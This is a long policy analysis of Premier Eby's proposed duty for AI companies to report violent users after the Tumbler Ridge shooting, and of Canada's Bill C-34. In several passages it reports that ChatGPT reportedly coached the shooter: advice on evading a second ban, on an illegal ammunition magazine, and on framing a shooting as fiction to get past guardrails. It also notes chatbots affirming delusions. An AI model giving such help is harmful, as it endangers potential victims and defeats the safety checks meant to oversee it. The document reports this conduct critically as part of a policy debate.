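Eby described the rule most fully on 27 February, when The Canadian Press quoted him asking for "a national threshold where all AI companies must report" and for "clear consequences" if they failed to. paNOW's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* (2026) reports that three days earlier he said a clear threshold would protect the companies as well as the public, because a company that handed over a user's conversations would be "just following the law".

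That was a good point, because a company that reports people on its own judgement may anger its customers, and victims may sue if it stays silent. If a legal rule is clear enough to follow, the company can tell both groups that it did what the law required.

Eby's government kept changing its description of what the rule would cover. In April, Rick Glumac, the minister of state for AI, asked in a B.C. government (2026) release for thresholds for "serious safety concerns or credible risks", which need not involve a plan. In May, Eby spoke of people planning "harm to others". In June, Niki Sharma, the attorney general, wanted companies to report "credible threats of violence or plans for harm", according to another B.C. government release. Later that month, Sharma added threats of self-harm in a B.C. government statement with the mother of a 13-year-old who had taken her own life. But Eby was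 still talking in June about users who plan a violent crime, according to *B.C. premier calls for stronger AI chatbot reporting requirements* (Kaur, 2026).

These versions would have had different results in June 2025. A rule about planning might not have covered Van Rootselaar, for the reason OpenAI gave. A rule about threats might not have either, because someone who describes a shooting to a chatbot hasn't necessarily threatened anybody. Glumac's wording, "credible risks", is the broadest and probably would have covered her, since some OpenAI staff reportedly saw a possible risk of real violence. The narrower wording Eby preferred may not fit the case that inspired the law.

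A lawmaker could also drop the requirement for a plan and keep the rule fairly narrow in other ways. The federal online harms bill, House of Commons of Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), refers to "reasonable grounds to suspect" a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, though it uses those words for guidelines, not for a duty. That wording requires a risk of severe harm but no date, named victim or finished plan.

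Including self-harm would make the rule cover far more people. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Among 900 million users, that would be 1.35 million people a week. Most of them need a crisis line or a doctor, and a police visit could make things worse for some. Eby's published remarks were about harm to others, and there are good reasons to treat self-harm separately.

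### What else did Eby leave open?

Eby did not say who would have to judge a conversation before the police saw it. In March he objected to OpenAI's internal deliberations, but somebody has to choose which conversations to report. If a flag from the software is enough, officers will get a huge number of reports. If a trained reviewer must agree first, the company keeps much of the discretion that Eby wanted to take away.

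It is also unclear whether companies would have to look for dangerous users or only report those they happened to find. If they only had to report what they found, they would have a reason to look less. An AI company could reduce its exposure by running fewer filters or employing fewer reviewers. Signal, a messaging service that encrypts conversations so that it cannot read them, would have almost nothing to report. A duty to search would close that gap, but it would require private companies to monitor what everyone writes to a chatbot.

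Eby wanted the reports to go to the police. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026), a post for a University of Minnesota law journal, instead proposes a tipline with independent experts who would decide which cases the police needed to see. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University in British Columbia, discusses a similar idea in *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?* He explains that Canadian banks send suspicious transactions to a federal agency, the Financial Transactions and Reports Analysis Centre, which decides what to pass on. Diab doubts that such an agency would solve the problem for chatbots, because it would still be working from fragments of conversation without knowing much about the person.

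He is right about an agency that receives only chats. But Parliament could let the agency's staff check a name against police records, which in this case would have shown the earlier gun seizure and the mental-health calls that OpenAI didn't know about. The check would intrude on the privacy of everyone a company reported, though much less than a police visit would.

Eby never specified the "clear consequences" either. For comparison, American law on child sexual abuse material sets a maximum fine of $850,000 for a first failure to report by a service with at least 100 million monthly users, according to Van Dort. OpenAI could easily afford that. A much larger fine would give it a stronger reason to comply, but also to report anyone who looked remotely worrying, since Eby proposed no penalty for an unwarranted report. The law could limit this by punishing a company for failing to review a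 case properly rather than for wrongly predicting what a user would do.

His plan also had no known protection for people whom companies reported by mistake, though he promised to protect the companies. If a company cannot face a privacy claim over a report it made in good faith, an innocent user has nobody to sue, even if the report led to a search of her home. The rules could at least entitle her to learn about the report afterwards and to have the police delete it. Otherwise, a false alarm could stay in a police database and affect how officers treat her years later.

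### What does the law already allow or require?

OpenAI could have called the police under existing law. Canada's federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act, lets a company disclose personal information without consent in an emergency that threatens someone's life, health or security. Van Dort points out that the law does not require this. Another clause lets a company go to the authorities on its own initiative when it has reasonable grounds to believe the information relates to a crime that someone has committed or is about to commit.

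American law is similar. The Stored Communications Act lets a provider disclose a customer's messages if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury "requires disclosure without delay". Both countries' exceptions are for emergencies, which may be one reason OpenAI's own test used the word "imminent". A cautious company lawyer could doubt whether several days of violent chats that named no date amounted to an emergency. Eby's threshold could have removed that doubt, which is probably the best legal argument for it.

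The Supreme Court of Canada considered a harder conflict between secrecy and safety in *Smith v. Jones* (1999). A defence lawyer had sent a client charged with aggravated sexual assault to a psychiatrist. The client described in detail a plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes in Vancouver's Downtown Eastside. Solicitor-client privilege covered the interview. It protects what people tell their lawyers and is about the strongest confidentiality in Canadian law. The psychiatrist asked the courts for permission to reveal what he had heard.

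The court held that public safety can override even this privilege, and told judges to consider three things:

- whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group
- whether the risk is of serious bodily harm or death
- whether the danger is imminent

In *Smith v. Jones*, the court interpreted the imminence requirement broadly. A threat must create a sense of urgency, but the urgency can concern some time in the future, and a court need not always set a time limit. On that reading, the eight months between OpenAI's review and the attack alone would not have ruled out disclosure. The requirement of an identifiable victim or group is harder to meet, because nothing public shows that Van Rootselaar had identified any victims by June 2025. A neighbourhood and a type of victim were enough in *Smith v. Jones*, but the plan in that case was very detailed.

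The decision does not require OpenAI to do anything. It concerns an exception to legal privilege, and it allowed but did not require the psychiatrist to speak. But if Canadian law sometimes lets an expert reveal what an accused man said while preparing his defence, it is hard to see why a conversation with ChatGPT should have stronger protection.

California went further in *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A patient at a university clinic in Berkeley told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could readily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the patient, thought he seemed rational and released him. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and the patient killed her. The state's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended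 victim when they determine, or should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. That may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps.

The American duty is wider than Eby's because it can require more than a call to the police. It is also narrower, because it arises from the relationship between a therapist and a patient, and many states have since limited it to threats against people the therapist can identify. It works through lawsuits after someone has been harmed, whereas Eby wanted a rule that told companies in advance what to do. The case also shows that a report to the police may not prevent a killing, since the psychologist did what Eby would require of an AI company and the patient still killed the woman he had threatened.

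Canada's Supreme Court has not adopted the *Tarasoff* duty. In *The Tumbler Ridge Shooting and Canada's AI Accountability Gap*, published on a technology law clinic's website, Danielle Giansante overlooks this difference when she argues that AI companies should have a reporting duty partly because health professionals must already report patients who pose a serious threat. Canadian doctors must report some things, such as suspected child abuse, but the general rule for dangerous patients is closer to allowing a report than requiring one. Her broader argument does not depend on the comparison with health professionals. Banks do not set their own thresholds for reporting suspected money laundering, and she sees no reason why AI companies should set theirs for reporting violence.

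Parliament answered several of the questions that Eby left open in its 2011 law on child sexual abuse material, the closest Canadian model. An internet provider must notify the police if it has reasonable grounds to believe that someone is using its service to commit an offence involving this material. It must also preserve the related data for a time. It does not have to search for the material, and nobody can sue it for a report made in good faith.

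It bars providers from revealing that they have made a report if this could harm an investigation, which would be controversial for violent chats. The emergency clause in the privacy law does nearly the opposite, requiring a company to tell the person in writing, without delay, that it has disclosed their information. A sensible rule for violent chats might keep the report secret while the police investigate and require notice to the user afterwards.

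The model also has a basic limit because a violent conversation, unlike an abusive image, usually isn't itself evidence of a crime, so a reviewer has to predict what the user will do. Diab makes this objection to the comparisons with banks, doctors and internet providers. Professionals who assess threats look at a person's intent, capability, history and access to weapons, and still often struggle.

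Article 18 of the European Union's Digital Services Act, which Van Dort cites as a precedent, imposes a more general duty. It requires services that store content for their users to report suspected crimes that threaten someone's life or safety, including crimes that are likely to happen. Lawyers could argue about whether a chatbot is such a service, but the article shows that a legislature can require companies to report likely future crimes without having to be certain.

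### How many of the reports would be wrong?

Very few people plan a mass killing, so even an accurate filter will mostly flag people who are not planning one. The following figures are illustrative, not estimates of how well OpenAI's systems work.

Suppose a chatbot has 900 million weekly users, roughly ChatGPT's scale, and 900 of them, or one in a million, are planning violence. Suppose also that a filter catches 810 of those 900 (90 per cent), misses the other 90, and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else, which is about 900,000 people. If the company sent every flag to the police, about one report in 1,100 would identify someone planning violence.

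If human reviewers read all the flagged conversations, removed 99 per cent of the false ones and kept all the true ones, they would send on 810 true reports and about 9,000 false ones. About one referral in twelve would be right. At five minutes a conversation, this would take almost 1,900 people working full time.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the next table shows.

| Assumption changed | True referrals a week | False referrals a week | Share that are right |
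|---|---|---|---|
| None | 810 | 9,000 | About 1 in 12 |
| Planners are ten times rarer | 81 | 9,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| Reviewers remove 90 per cent of false flags, not 99 | 810 | 90,000 | About 1 in 110 |
| The filter wrongly flags 0.01 per cent, not 0.1 | 810 | 900 | About 1 in 2 |

One in twelve isn't obviously a bad rate. Police follow up plenty of tips that lead nowhere, and many officers would gladly take a list where one person in twelve was planning to kill. If one user in 50 were Canadian, Canadian police would get about 200 referrals a week, 16 of them correct. Whether that is tolerable depends on what police do about the other 180 or so people. A quick records check does them little harm, but 180 armed visits a week would eventually get somebody hurt.

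The example also suggests that OpenAI makes far fewer referrals than a broad rule would require. Its figure of just over 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026 is about 15 a week worldwide, compared with nearly 10,000 a week in the example. OpenAI's reviewers may be much stricter than those in the example, or dangerous users may be much rarer than it assumes. Nobody outside the company can tell which without knowing how many flags it reviews.

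The calculation is a strong argument against removing OpenAI's internal review, which Eby seemed to want to do in March. In the example, the reviewers raise the share of correct reports from one in 1,100 to one in twelve. Eby could reasonably object to OpenAI making the final decision, but the police would still need someone to review the reports before receiving them.

It bears much less on the Tumbler Ridge case. By the time OpenAI's leaders made their decision, staff had read the conversations and some had reportedly urged a referral. Van Rootselaar was then in a much smaller group than the 900,000 people with a flag, because her conversations still worried trained staff after they had read them.

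A law could require the company to make a referral when its own reviewers conclude that a user poses a serious risk to other people's lives, and bar executives from overruling them. This would produce far fewer false alarms than a rule based on flags, and it would require no monitoring beyond what the company already does. Parliament would still have to decide how many reviewers must agree, since OpenAI's staff were reportedly divided. Companies might respond by discouraging staff from writing down their worries. Regulators could partly guard against this by requiring a record of every escalated case and inspecting a sample.

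### Would it make companies spy on their users?

Emily Laidlaw, who holds a research chair in cybersecurity law at the University of Calgary, told paNOW in February that police should investigate a real concern about people's safety "even if it's not imminent". That standard would have favoured a referral in June 2025. But she also said that reporting every suspicion was "just not workable", because the police could not handle the volume and companies would report harmless behaviour. A similar proposal in 2021 met so much opposition that the federal government did not act on it.

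Her two positions are compatible if the law sets the right limits. She told The Logic that the government would have to define the threshold "very narrowly". It could do so by requiring a risk of death or serious injury and a human reviewer's reasons for believing the risk is real, without requiring the attack to be imminent. OpenAI's old test did require imminence, and that requirement seems to be the part that failed.

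Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, objects to the reporting duty itself. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026), he argues that it would encourage companies to watch their customers more closely, and that the same standard would presumably spread to emails, text messages and documents in online storage. He accepts that, in hindsight, a report would have been better than a ban alone, but he would judge OpenAI by its processes and whether it followed them. He would start by requiring companies to publish their standards and the number of reports they make each year.

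Publishing a company's reporting rule would help outsiders judge it, but it would have made little difference in this case, because OpenAI's requirement of an imminent risk was already publicly known. Geist also says the government should develop uniform requirements if companies' standards turn out to be too strict, which puts him closer to Eby than the title of his article suggests.

His worry about email is harder to answer. A chatbot company already processes what its users write in order to reply, whereas many people would be shocked to learn that staff at their email provider read their drafts. Lawmakers could limit the duty to chatbots, but they would have to explain why the same words were reportable in a chatbot conversation and private in an email draft. One possible reason is that a chatbot can answer, so it can encourage or help someone who is thinking about violence. Sharma's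 version would lose that distinction because it included social media companies.

Meredith Whittaker, the president of Signal, represents the strongest form of the privacy position in this debate. *In the Wake of Tumbler Ridge, Can We Trade Privacy for Safety?*, from McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology & Democracy, introduces an interview with her about why that trade might not be worth making. According to the introduction, there is almost certainly illegal activity on Signal that she does not know about. Signal accepts this so that nobody can turn its service into a surveillance tool. ChatGPT doesn't offer that secrecy, since OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them. A reporting rule would change what OpenAI does with some of the chats it reads, but the same rule would require Signal to break its own encryption.

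Users may also change what they say. An article in The Tyee (2026) warns that the most vulnerable people might stop talking about their thoughts if they believed a chatbot could report them, and notes that this effect on people seeking help "has not been studied". It could lead to deaths as well as a loss of privacy, because someone who might have accepted a chatbot's advice to see a doctor would say nothing. But OpenAI already tells users that it may refer them to the police, so the question is how many more would stay silent if the law required it. Researchers could test this by giving people different descriptions of a chatbot's reporting policy and comparing what they were willing to discuss.

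Canada's civil-liberties groups have mostly addressed the wider use of AI by the state. In its submission *People’s Consultation on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the International Civil Liberties Monitoring Group (ICLMG), a coalition of 45 organisations, calls for a ban on AI systems that assess a person's risk of committing a crime solely from profiling or personality traits. The submission does not discuss Tumbler Ridge or reports from chatbots. The ban would allow a referral based on what someone wrote, but it might prohibit a filter that scored users as dangerous because they were young, lonely and interested in guns. A reporting law should therefore require reviewers to point to specific statements or requests.

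A reporting law also raises a constitutional issue, because section 8 of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms protects people against unreasonable search and seizure by the state. Under the test in Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026), a law that authorises a search must intrude on privacy no more than reasonably necessary. If the law orders a company to scan and report, a defendant can more easily argue that the company is working for the state than if it had chosen to call the police itself. This is another reason to prefer a duty that begins when reviewers are already alarmed.

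Diab would have governments negotiate voluntary standards with each company instead of imposing a legal duty. He describes assurances that OpenAI gave Ottawa in March, including a promise to re-examine past cases under its new protocols. Voluntary agreements can change quickly as people learn what works. But a company can withdraw from an agreement or never sign one, and the next user who alarms a reviewer may be using that company's chatbot.

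### Should the law deal with the chatbot instead?

On the day federal ministers met OpenAI, two researchers at McGill University sent the ministers a different proposal. Their paper, *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* (Owen and Hayes, 2026), recommended a general safety duty for chatbots, enforced by a regulator. Companies would have to assess their products' risks, including violence and self-harm, and publish plans to reduce them. They would also have to disclose how they flag conversations and when they contact the police, and meet design standards for users under 18.

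Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes feared that politicians would concentrate on reporting, which they called "a last-resort mechanism" that begins only when harm is imminent. They wanted the law to apply earlier, when companies design chatbots and decide what the chatbots will do. Their description is a little unfair, because it fits OpenAI's old test for reporting better than the rule Eby wanted. A law that required reporting even when no attack was imminent could have brought in the police eight months before the Tumbler Ridge attack.

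Their main point has become stronger since they wrote it. If Follman's reports are accurate, ChatGPT gave the shooter advice on avoiding another ban and on an illegal ammunition magazine. Eby's rule would have required OpenAI to tell the police about her, but not to stop ChatGPT from helping her. If she used ChatGPT to plan the attack, as Eby said in May, a duty to build better technical guardrails should be at least as urgent as a duty to report.

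Laidlaw took a similar approach on 15 April. The Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications' *Evidence* (2026) records her saying that companies should have to consider safety when they design an AI system, monitor it, act on problems and report to an oversight body. She favoured this partly because other countries are writing similar laws, which makes it easier to hold a global company to account. But she acknowledged that this approach has a weakness, since managing a risk "assumes we're okay with a certain error rate", and she thought some uses of AI should be off limits.

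A safety duty would not have settled what to do about one frightening user. Owen and Hayes argue that, with a regulator in place, the government would already have known OpenAI's reporting threshold and would not have had to learn about its failures from a newspaper. That is probably true, but a regulator might have approved the "imminent and credible risk" threshold in 2025, because it sounded reasonable and the case against it became obvious only after the attack.

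The two ideas are more compatible than the debate suggests. Owen and Hayes thought OpenAI's concern about sending police to a young person's home was "not entirely unreasonable", but that the company should not make that choice alone and a regulatory framework should set the thresholds. Eby's rule could be part of such a framework, with a regulator to write the details he left out and revise them if the reports turned out to be mostly wrong.

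The second account shows why a reporting duty and a safety duty would both be needed. OpenAI has not said whether its systems flagged that account. If they did not, a duty to report what its reviewers found would have produced no report in the months when the shooter was preparing. A safety duty could have made OpenAI test how reliably it caught people who returned after a ban for violence. If it had caught her, a reporting duty would have determined whether it told anyone or only closed the account, as it had the first time.

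## How did Ottawa respond, and how much was due to Eby?

The federal government began pressing OpenAI within days of the Journal's story. In June 2026 it introduced a bill to regulate chatbots, which was still before a House of Commons committee in early December. The bill would create a regulator to advise companies on when to call the police, which is much weaker than the legal duty Eby wanted. Eby probably helped keep police reporting on the federal agenda, but Ottawa would likely have done most of this without him.

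### Solomon's demands

Evan Solomon, the federal AI minister, met OpenAI's safety staff on 24 February and spoke to Sam Altman on 4 March, a day before Eby did. He told Altman that Canadian experts should assess the chats OpenAI flagged. Solomon gave a fuller account on 14 April, when senators questioned him in a session recorded in Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He said he had made "five important requests", but he named only four:

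- OpenAI should involve Canadian mental-health and legal experts when it decides whether to escalate a case.
- It should have direct contact with the RCMP. Solomon complained that its system had reported to the FBI.
- It should go back over the past year's flags and reassess them.
- It should let the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a federal body that studies the risks of AI, examine its safety protocols.

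OpenAI had already promised direct police contacts in its letter of 26 February, two days after Solomon's first meeting, so the call with Altman added little on that point. The third request, to re-examine past cases, was probably the most useful, because it could have turned up other users whom OpenAI had banned for violence and not looked at again. OpenAI agreed to this in March but has not published what it found.

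All four requests depended on OpenAI's cooperation. Solomon told the senators that the government would not "rely simply on self-regulation", but that he wanted the institute's assessment before deciding what the rules should be. He had met Anthropic, a rival AI company, that morning and said he had raised how it escalates worrying cases. So by April he was treating the problem as industry-wide, as Eby had since February. But Solomon was trying to improve OpenAI's judgement, while Eby wanted the law to replace some of that judgement.

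### Courting the industry while regulating it

The government launched its national AI strategy in early June, in the same few weeks as an online safety bill and a privacy bill, according to *Here's what you need to know about Ottawa's new policies* (Karadeglija, 2026). A strategy cannot oblige a company to report anyone, so a reporting duty would require legislation. The privacy bill could have included one, since it updates the law that lets companies disclose personal information in an emergency. When Solomon described his plans for the bill in April, though, he mentioned children's data, automated decisions and a right to have information deleted, but not the police.

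He had told the senators that the strategy would have three chapters, called "protect", "empower" and "build". Ottawa had already committed money to the last of these, setting up a $300 million fund to help smaller companies pay for computing power and budgeting $1.7 billion over 13 years to attract 1,000 leading scientists and their teams in AI and other fields. Solomon argued that this was compatible with regulation because people will not use a technology they distrust. He put the rate of AI adoption in Canada at only 12 per cent.

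That is a reasonable argument for some rules, but it does not help a minister decide what to do about a rule that would drive a company away. Geist (2026), writing just before the launch, thought the strategy would fail because the government's other digital policies were working against it. He said global technology companies were alarmed and Canadian ones were openly considering leaving.

The government had just backed down on one of those policies. On 3 June it announced that it would override the broadcasting regulator's decision on how much streaming services must contribute to Canadian content, and promised the affected industries $600 million of public money instead. Geist attributed the reversal to trade negotiations with the United States. If he is right, enough US trade pressure will lead Ottawa to drop a rule that American technology companies dislike.

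Little so far suggests that the online safety bill is heading the same way. Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing prepared for the minister the day after he introduced the bill, quotes Google as "committed to working with the federal government" on higher standards and Meta as still assessing the bill. Companies often welcome a bill in public and lobby over the details later, so these statements are weak evidence of support.

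British Columbia had the same conflict of aims. One of its ministers was talking with OpenAI about a possible office on the afternoon of the attack, and Eby accused ChatGPT in a speech meant to attract technology companies. His reporting rule suited that audience fairly well. OpenAI already employs people to review alarming chats, so sending more of those chats to the police would cost it much less than redesigning the chatbot.

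### What Bill C-34 would require

Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, is chiefly a child-safety bill. Marc Miller, the minister of Canadian identity and culture, introduced it on 10 June. Its best-known measure would keep children under 16 off social media unless a platform satisfied a new regulator, the Digital Safety Commission, that it had adequate safeguards. That measure would not have affected Van Rootselaar's use of ChatGPT, because the age limit does not cover chatbots and she was 17 or 18 when OpenAI reviewed her account.

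Other parts of the bill do cover them. A chatbot company would have to take adequate steps to stop its product from inciting violence or encouraging acts that could kill or seriously injure someone. If a user expressed an intention to commit such an act, the chatbot would have to break off immediately and direct the user to a crisis service with a human available. These technical guardrails address what ChatGPT reportedly did for the shooter more directly than anything Eby proposed. But the crisis rule depends on the user expressing an intention, so someone who describes a shooting as fiction, as ChatGPT reportedly advised the shooter to do, might never trigger it.

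The provisions on notifying police are less strict. The Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP about a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person, and on what information to send. The table compares this with what Eby requested.

| Eby's request | Bill C-34 as introduced |
|---|---|
| A rule for every AI company in Canada | Rules for chatbots above a size that cabinet will set, plus smaller ones that cabinet considers a significant risk |
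| A duty to tell the police | Guidelines on when a company should tell them |
| A minimum threshold set by law | A broad description of the danger, with the details left to the Commission |
| Clear consequences for silence | No duty to follow the guidelines, and so apparently no penalty for ignoring them |

Companies would also have to disclose any criteria they use for calling the police, how many times they called and which forces they contacted. The House of Commons of Canada text includes the words "if any", so a company could have no criteria at all. Still, the disclosures would fill some of the gaps in the referral figure that OpenAI published in October. On this point the bill is closer to Michael Geist's transparency proposal than to Eby's proposal.

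If the bill had been law in June 2025, OpenAI could still have decided that Van Rootselaar's chats fell short of the official guidelines and not called the police. But its leaders would have had more to explain if the guidelines had supported the employees who reportedly wanted to call. The bill would also let employees complain confidentially to the Commission about how their company was meeting its duties. Calling the police would not be one of those duties, so a complaint that an executive had refused to do it might fall outside the Commission's remit.

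The bill's duties on social media companies do not apply to private messages, so they would not have covered the Discord messages in which prosecutors say the shooter and James Cody Bryant discussed her target. The bill also does not require companies to search for harmful content. Both limits protect privacy, and Parliament may well be right to keep them, but they mean the bill would have missed some of the most specific warnings in this case.

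Civil-liberties critics think the bill would still encourage too much surveillance. Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, an article reposted by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that unclear duties and penalties of up to 3 per cent of global revenue will make companies overcautious. The argument is stronger for the crisis rule, which is compulsory, than for the police guidelines. But a nervous company might treat the guidelines as compulsory too, which would give Eby something close to the rule he wanted without Parliament having voted for it.

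### A bill in committee

The House of Commons began its second-reading debate, on the bill's general principles, on 21 October. It then sent the bill to its heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November, according to Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026). Miller testified on 1 December. On 5 December, one day of public testimony remained and the committee was due to consider amendments in the new year, according to *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026), a post on the Canadian media-policy blog MediaPolicy.ca.

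Guidelines would be slow to arrive even if the bill passed quickly. The Commission would take about 18 months to set up, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). If the bill became law in spring 2027, for example, and work on the Commission began then, the Commission would be ready around autumn 2028, more than two and a half years after the attack. In *Regulator First, Rules Later* (2026), Geist counted roughly 50 key decisions that the bill leaves to cabinet and the Commission. The bill also does not settle when to call the police.

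The Liberals have a majority, so they can pass the bill without help. The other parties have mostly argued about matters far from Tumbler Ridge:

- **Conservatives:** In June a spokesperson said the party would examine whether the bill protected children while safeguarding privacy. In October the MP Rachael Thomas saw "big questions" about the Commission's authority, reported Collins (2026), in *MPs eager to move forward on C-34*. The party also wants a narrower definition of online hate.
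- **Bloc Québécois:** The party, which runs candidates only in Quebec, joined the Conservatives in calling for transparency about the regulator.
- **New Democrats:** Their federal leader, Avi Lewis, asked whether the bill dealt with the root causes of online harm and warned of a "massive data grab for Big Tech", according to Karadeglija (2026).

None of these statements supports or opposes the police guidelines. Miller told the committee that he was open to amendments, though MediaPolicy.ca said that ministers always say so and rarely mean it. He is considering adding gaming platforms such as Roblox, which Van Rootselaar had used, to C-34. Collins (2026) reported in *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* that he had left them out in June partly because covering them would intrude on private messages.

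In September, after Mother Jones published its account of the shooter's chats, British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, called for changes to the Criminal Code that would make AI companies accountable. Federal Justice Minister Sean Fraser's office replied that the criminal law already applied equally to technology companies, and it pointed to Bill C-34. Law professor Robert Diab agreed that no change was necessary, according to The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026). He thought existing offences and the duties in the bill would give police and prosecutors enough to work with.

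The province is not known to have introduced a reporting law of its own, under Eby or since. When Sharma responded to Bill C-34 in June, she cited a provincial law, the Intimate Images Protection Act, as evidence of leadership, but that law deals with a different harm. Lorne Doerkson's Conservative government is not known to have taken up Eby's threshold.

### What did Canadians want?

The polling on AI rules from after the shooting does not measure support for Eby's proposal. The June briefing by Canadian Heritage cites a recent Leger poll in which 77 per cent of respondents backed a tough approach to regulating social media platforms and AI tools. The question combined two industries, and someone who wanted stricter rules for Instagram might have had no opinion about ChatGPT. In a 2025 survey by the Dais, a policy institute in Toronto, 69 per cent wanted the government to make online platforms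 act responsibly. The two polls asked different questions, so the difference between 69 and 77 should not be treated as the effect of Tumbler Ridge.

A November poll found that Canadians supported a social media ban for young people but did not want to give their digital ID to big technology companies, according to a headline in The Wire Report. People may be similarly torn about chatbots, wanting companies to catch the next shooter without reading everyone's chats. A useful poll would describe a specific reporting rule and roughly how many innocent people companies would report to the police under it, then ask whether respondents supported the rule.

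### Which explanation of the shooting shaped the bill?

In February, Eby said OpenAI had seen a warning and failed to call the police. The obvious remedy was to require companies to report such warnings to the police, but Ottawa chose a bill that treats chatbots mainly as unsafe products, especially for children.

Taylor Owen and Helen Hayes had argued for that approach in the proposal they sent to Solomon and Miller on 24 February. The bill includes most of their recommendations, but that does not prove they persuaded anyone. An earlier online harms bill, C-63, had contained similar duties for social media before it died in January 2025. Owen and Hayes also cited a second scandal, from January 2026, in which people used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to create millions of sexualised images of women and children without consent. So there was already a case for regulating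 chatbots before anyone knew about the shooter's account.

The product-safety argument grew stronger as more came out about ChatGPT's replies. Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist in British Columbia, told The Canadian Press in June that chatbots "tend to affirm whatever the user is saying", which he thought could be really dangerous for people with delusions. He wanted Ottawa to go further on this than the bill does. Even Sharma's request in September, after reports that ChatGPT had coached the shooter, covered more than the failure to make a phone call.

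Privacy advocates may have influenced the bill's limits, and they got some of what they wanted. Geist (2026) argued in March that Bill C-63 had failed largely because it tried to do too much, including changing the Criminal Code, and that adding chatbots to a new version risked the same result. The government did add chatbots, but it did not change the Criminal Code. It also left out a general duty to report to the police like the one in its abandoned 2021 proposal.

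The bill addresses mental health mostly through its crisis rule. Wyatt Tessari L’Allié, founder of the advocacy group Artificial Intelligence Governance and Safety Canada, wanted something similar for users in distress. But directing someone to a crisis service helps only if the service offers good care. Charlotte Moore Hepburn, a doctor at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, told the committee that regulation should come with more mental-health services for young people. MediaPolicy.ca pointed out that the provinces are responsible for those services.

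The bill does not deal with how the shooter got her guns or reduce Canada's dependence on American AI companies. Critics would use public AI to reduce that dependence.

Miller also cited Tumbler Ridge as one consequence of online hate, telling the committee on 1 December that "this type of hate has real-world consequences". Police have not announced a motive, and the public evidence from the shooter's chats mostly concerns violence and notoriety, so online hate is a poor explanation for what is known of this case. His remark shows how far the federal debate had moved from Eby's complaint by December, when the shooting had become a general example of harm on the internet.

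### How much was Eby's doing?

The Web Summit speech cannot have started the federal response, because Solomon had summoned OpenAI 11 weeks earlier. The Logic reported that ministers began talking publicly about regulating chatbots after the Journal's story. In March the government reconvened an expert group on online safety to advise it on new issues, including AI. Miller introduced Bill C-34 just over four weeks after the speech, which is very little time to design a 130-section law and a regulator to enforce it, though enough to add a clause.

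Eby's demands in February are a more plausible influence. By 23 February, the day of Solomon's summons, he was asking Ottawa for a national threshold, and his government had written to federal ministers by the end of that week. But both governments were reacting to the same newspaper report, and Solomon could have decided to ask OpenAI why it had stayed silent without Eby's prompting.

Sharma provided the best evidence that Eby's main request failed. In a B.C. government release, she said the bill included many elements she had asked for, such as age-appropriate design standards and oversight of the platforms, but "does fall short" of the clear national reporting threshold her government wanted. She had good reason to claim a victory, so her admission is credible. The elements she welcomed are weaker evidence of the province's influence, because other people had been asking for them too.

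The strongest case for Eby's influence rests on the bill's section on police guidelines. The government had reason to avoid the subject after the reaction to its 2021 proposal, yet it included a provision that closely fits his complaint. Eby was the most prominent politician asking for a reporting rule, and he could easily have criticized a bill that left police out entirely. He may well have made the section more likely, but the bill does not follow his wording. He usually spoke of people *planning* violence, while the bill refers to a *risk* that someone will commit it.

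Prime Minister Mark Carney has been unwilling to share the credit. Asked in September about Sharma's Criminal Code proposal, he said his government had been considering the responsibilities of AI companies "independent of the B.C. attorney general", The Canadian Press reported. Although he was answering a question about a different request, and prime ministers rarely say that a premier made them act, his account fits the timeline.

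Federal drafts of Bill C-34 from March to June and the letters between the two governments could largely settle how much credit Eby deserves. He would deserve more if the police guidelines first appeared in a draft soon after British Columbia asked for a threshold and officials cited that request. He would deserve very little if Solomon's department had already included the guidelines in the plans it made after its first meeting with OpenAI.

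## Should Canada nationalize AI after Tumbler Ridge?

The Tumbler Ridge shooting is a weak reason for Canada to build its own AI, though there may be better ones. If a public chatbot had existed in June 2025, Van Rootselaar could still have used ChatGPT. If she had chosen the public one, its staff would have had to decide, as OpenAI's did, whether several days of violent messages justified calling the police.

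In May 2026 a civil-liberties group also raised a broader objection to the idea, warning that governments might respond to the killings by looking into what Canadians privately ask AI. Parts of that argument are sound, but they apply more to a broad reporting duty and to a lawful access bill that is close to becoming law than to public AI.

### What Sanders and Schneier proposed

Data scientist Nathan Sanders and computer security writer Bruce Schneier asked for "an AI model built and funded by Canada for Canadians" in their essay *OpenAI Has Shown It Cannot Be Trusted. Canada Needs Nationalized, Public AI*. The Globe and Mail, a Toronto newspaper, published it on 1 March, nine days after the Journal revealed the banned account. Sanders and Schneier wanted universities and public agencies to build and run the model as infrastructure, like the electricity grid. It might check radiology scans,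 tutor pupils on provincial curriculums and match job seekers with government programmes.

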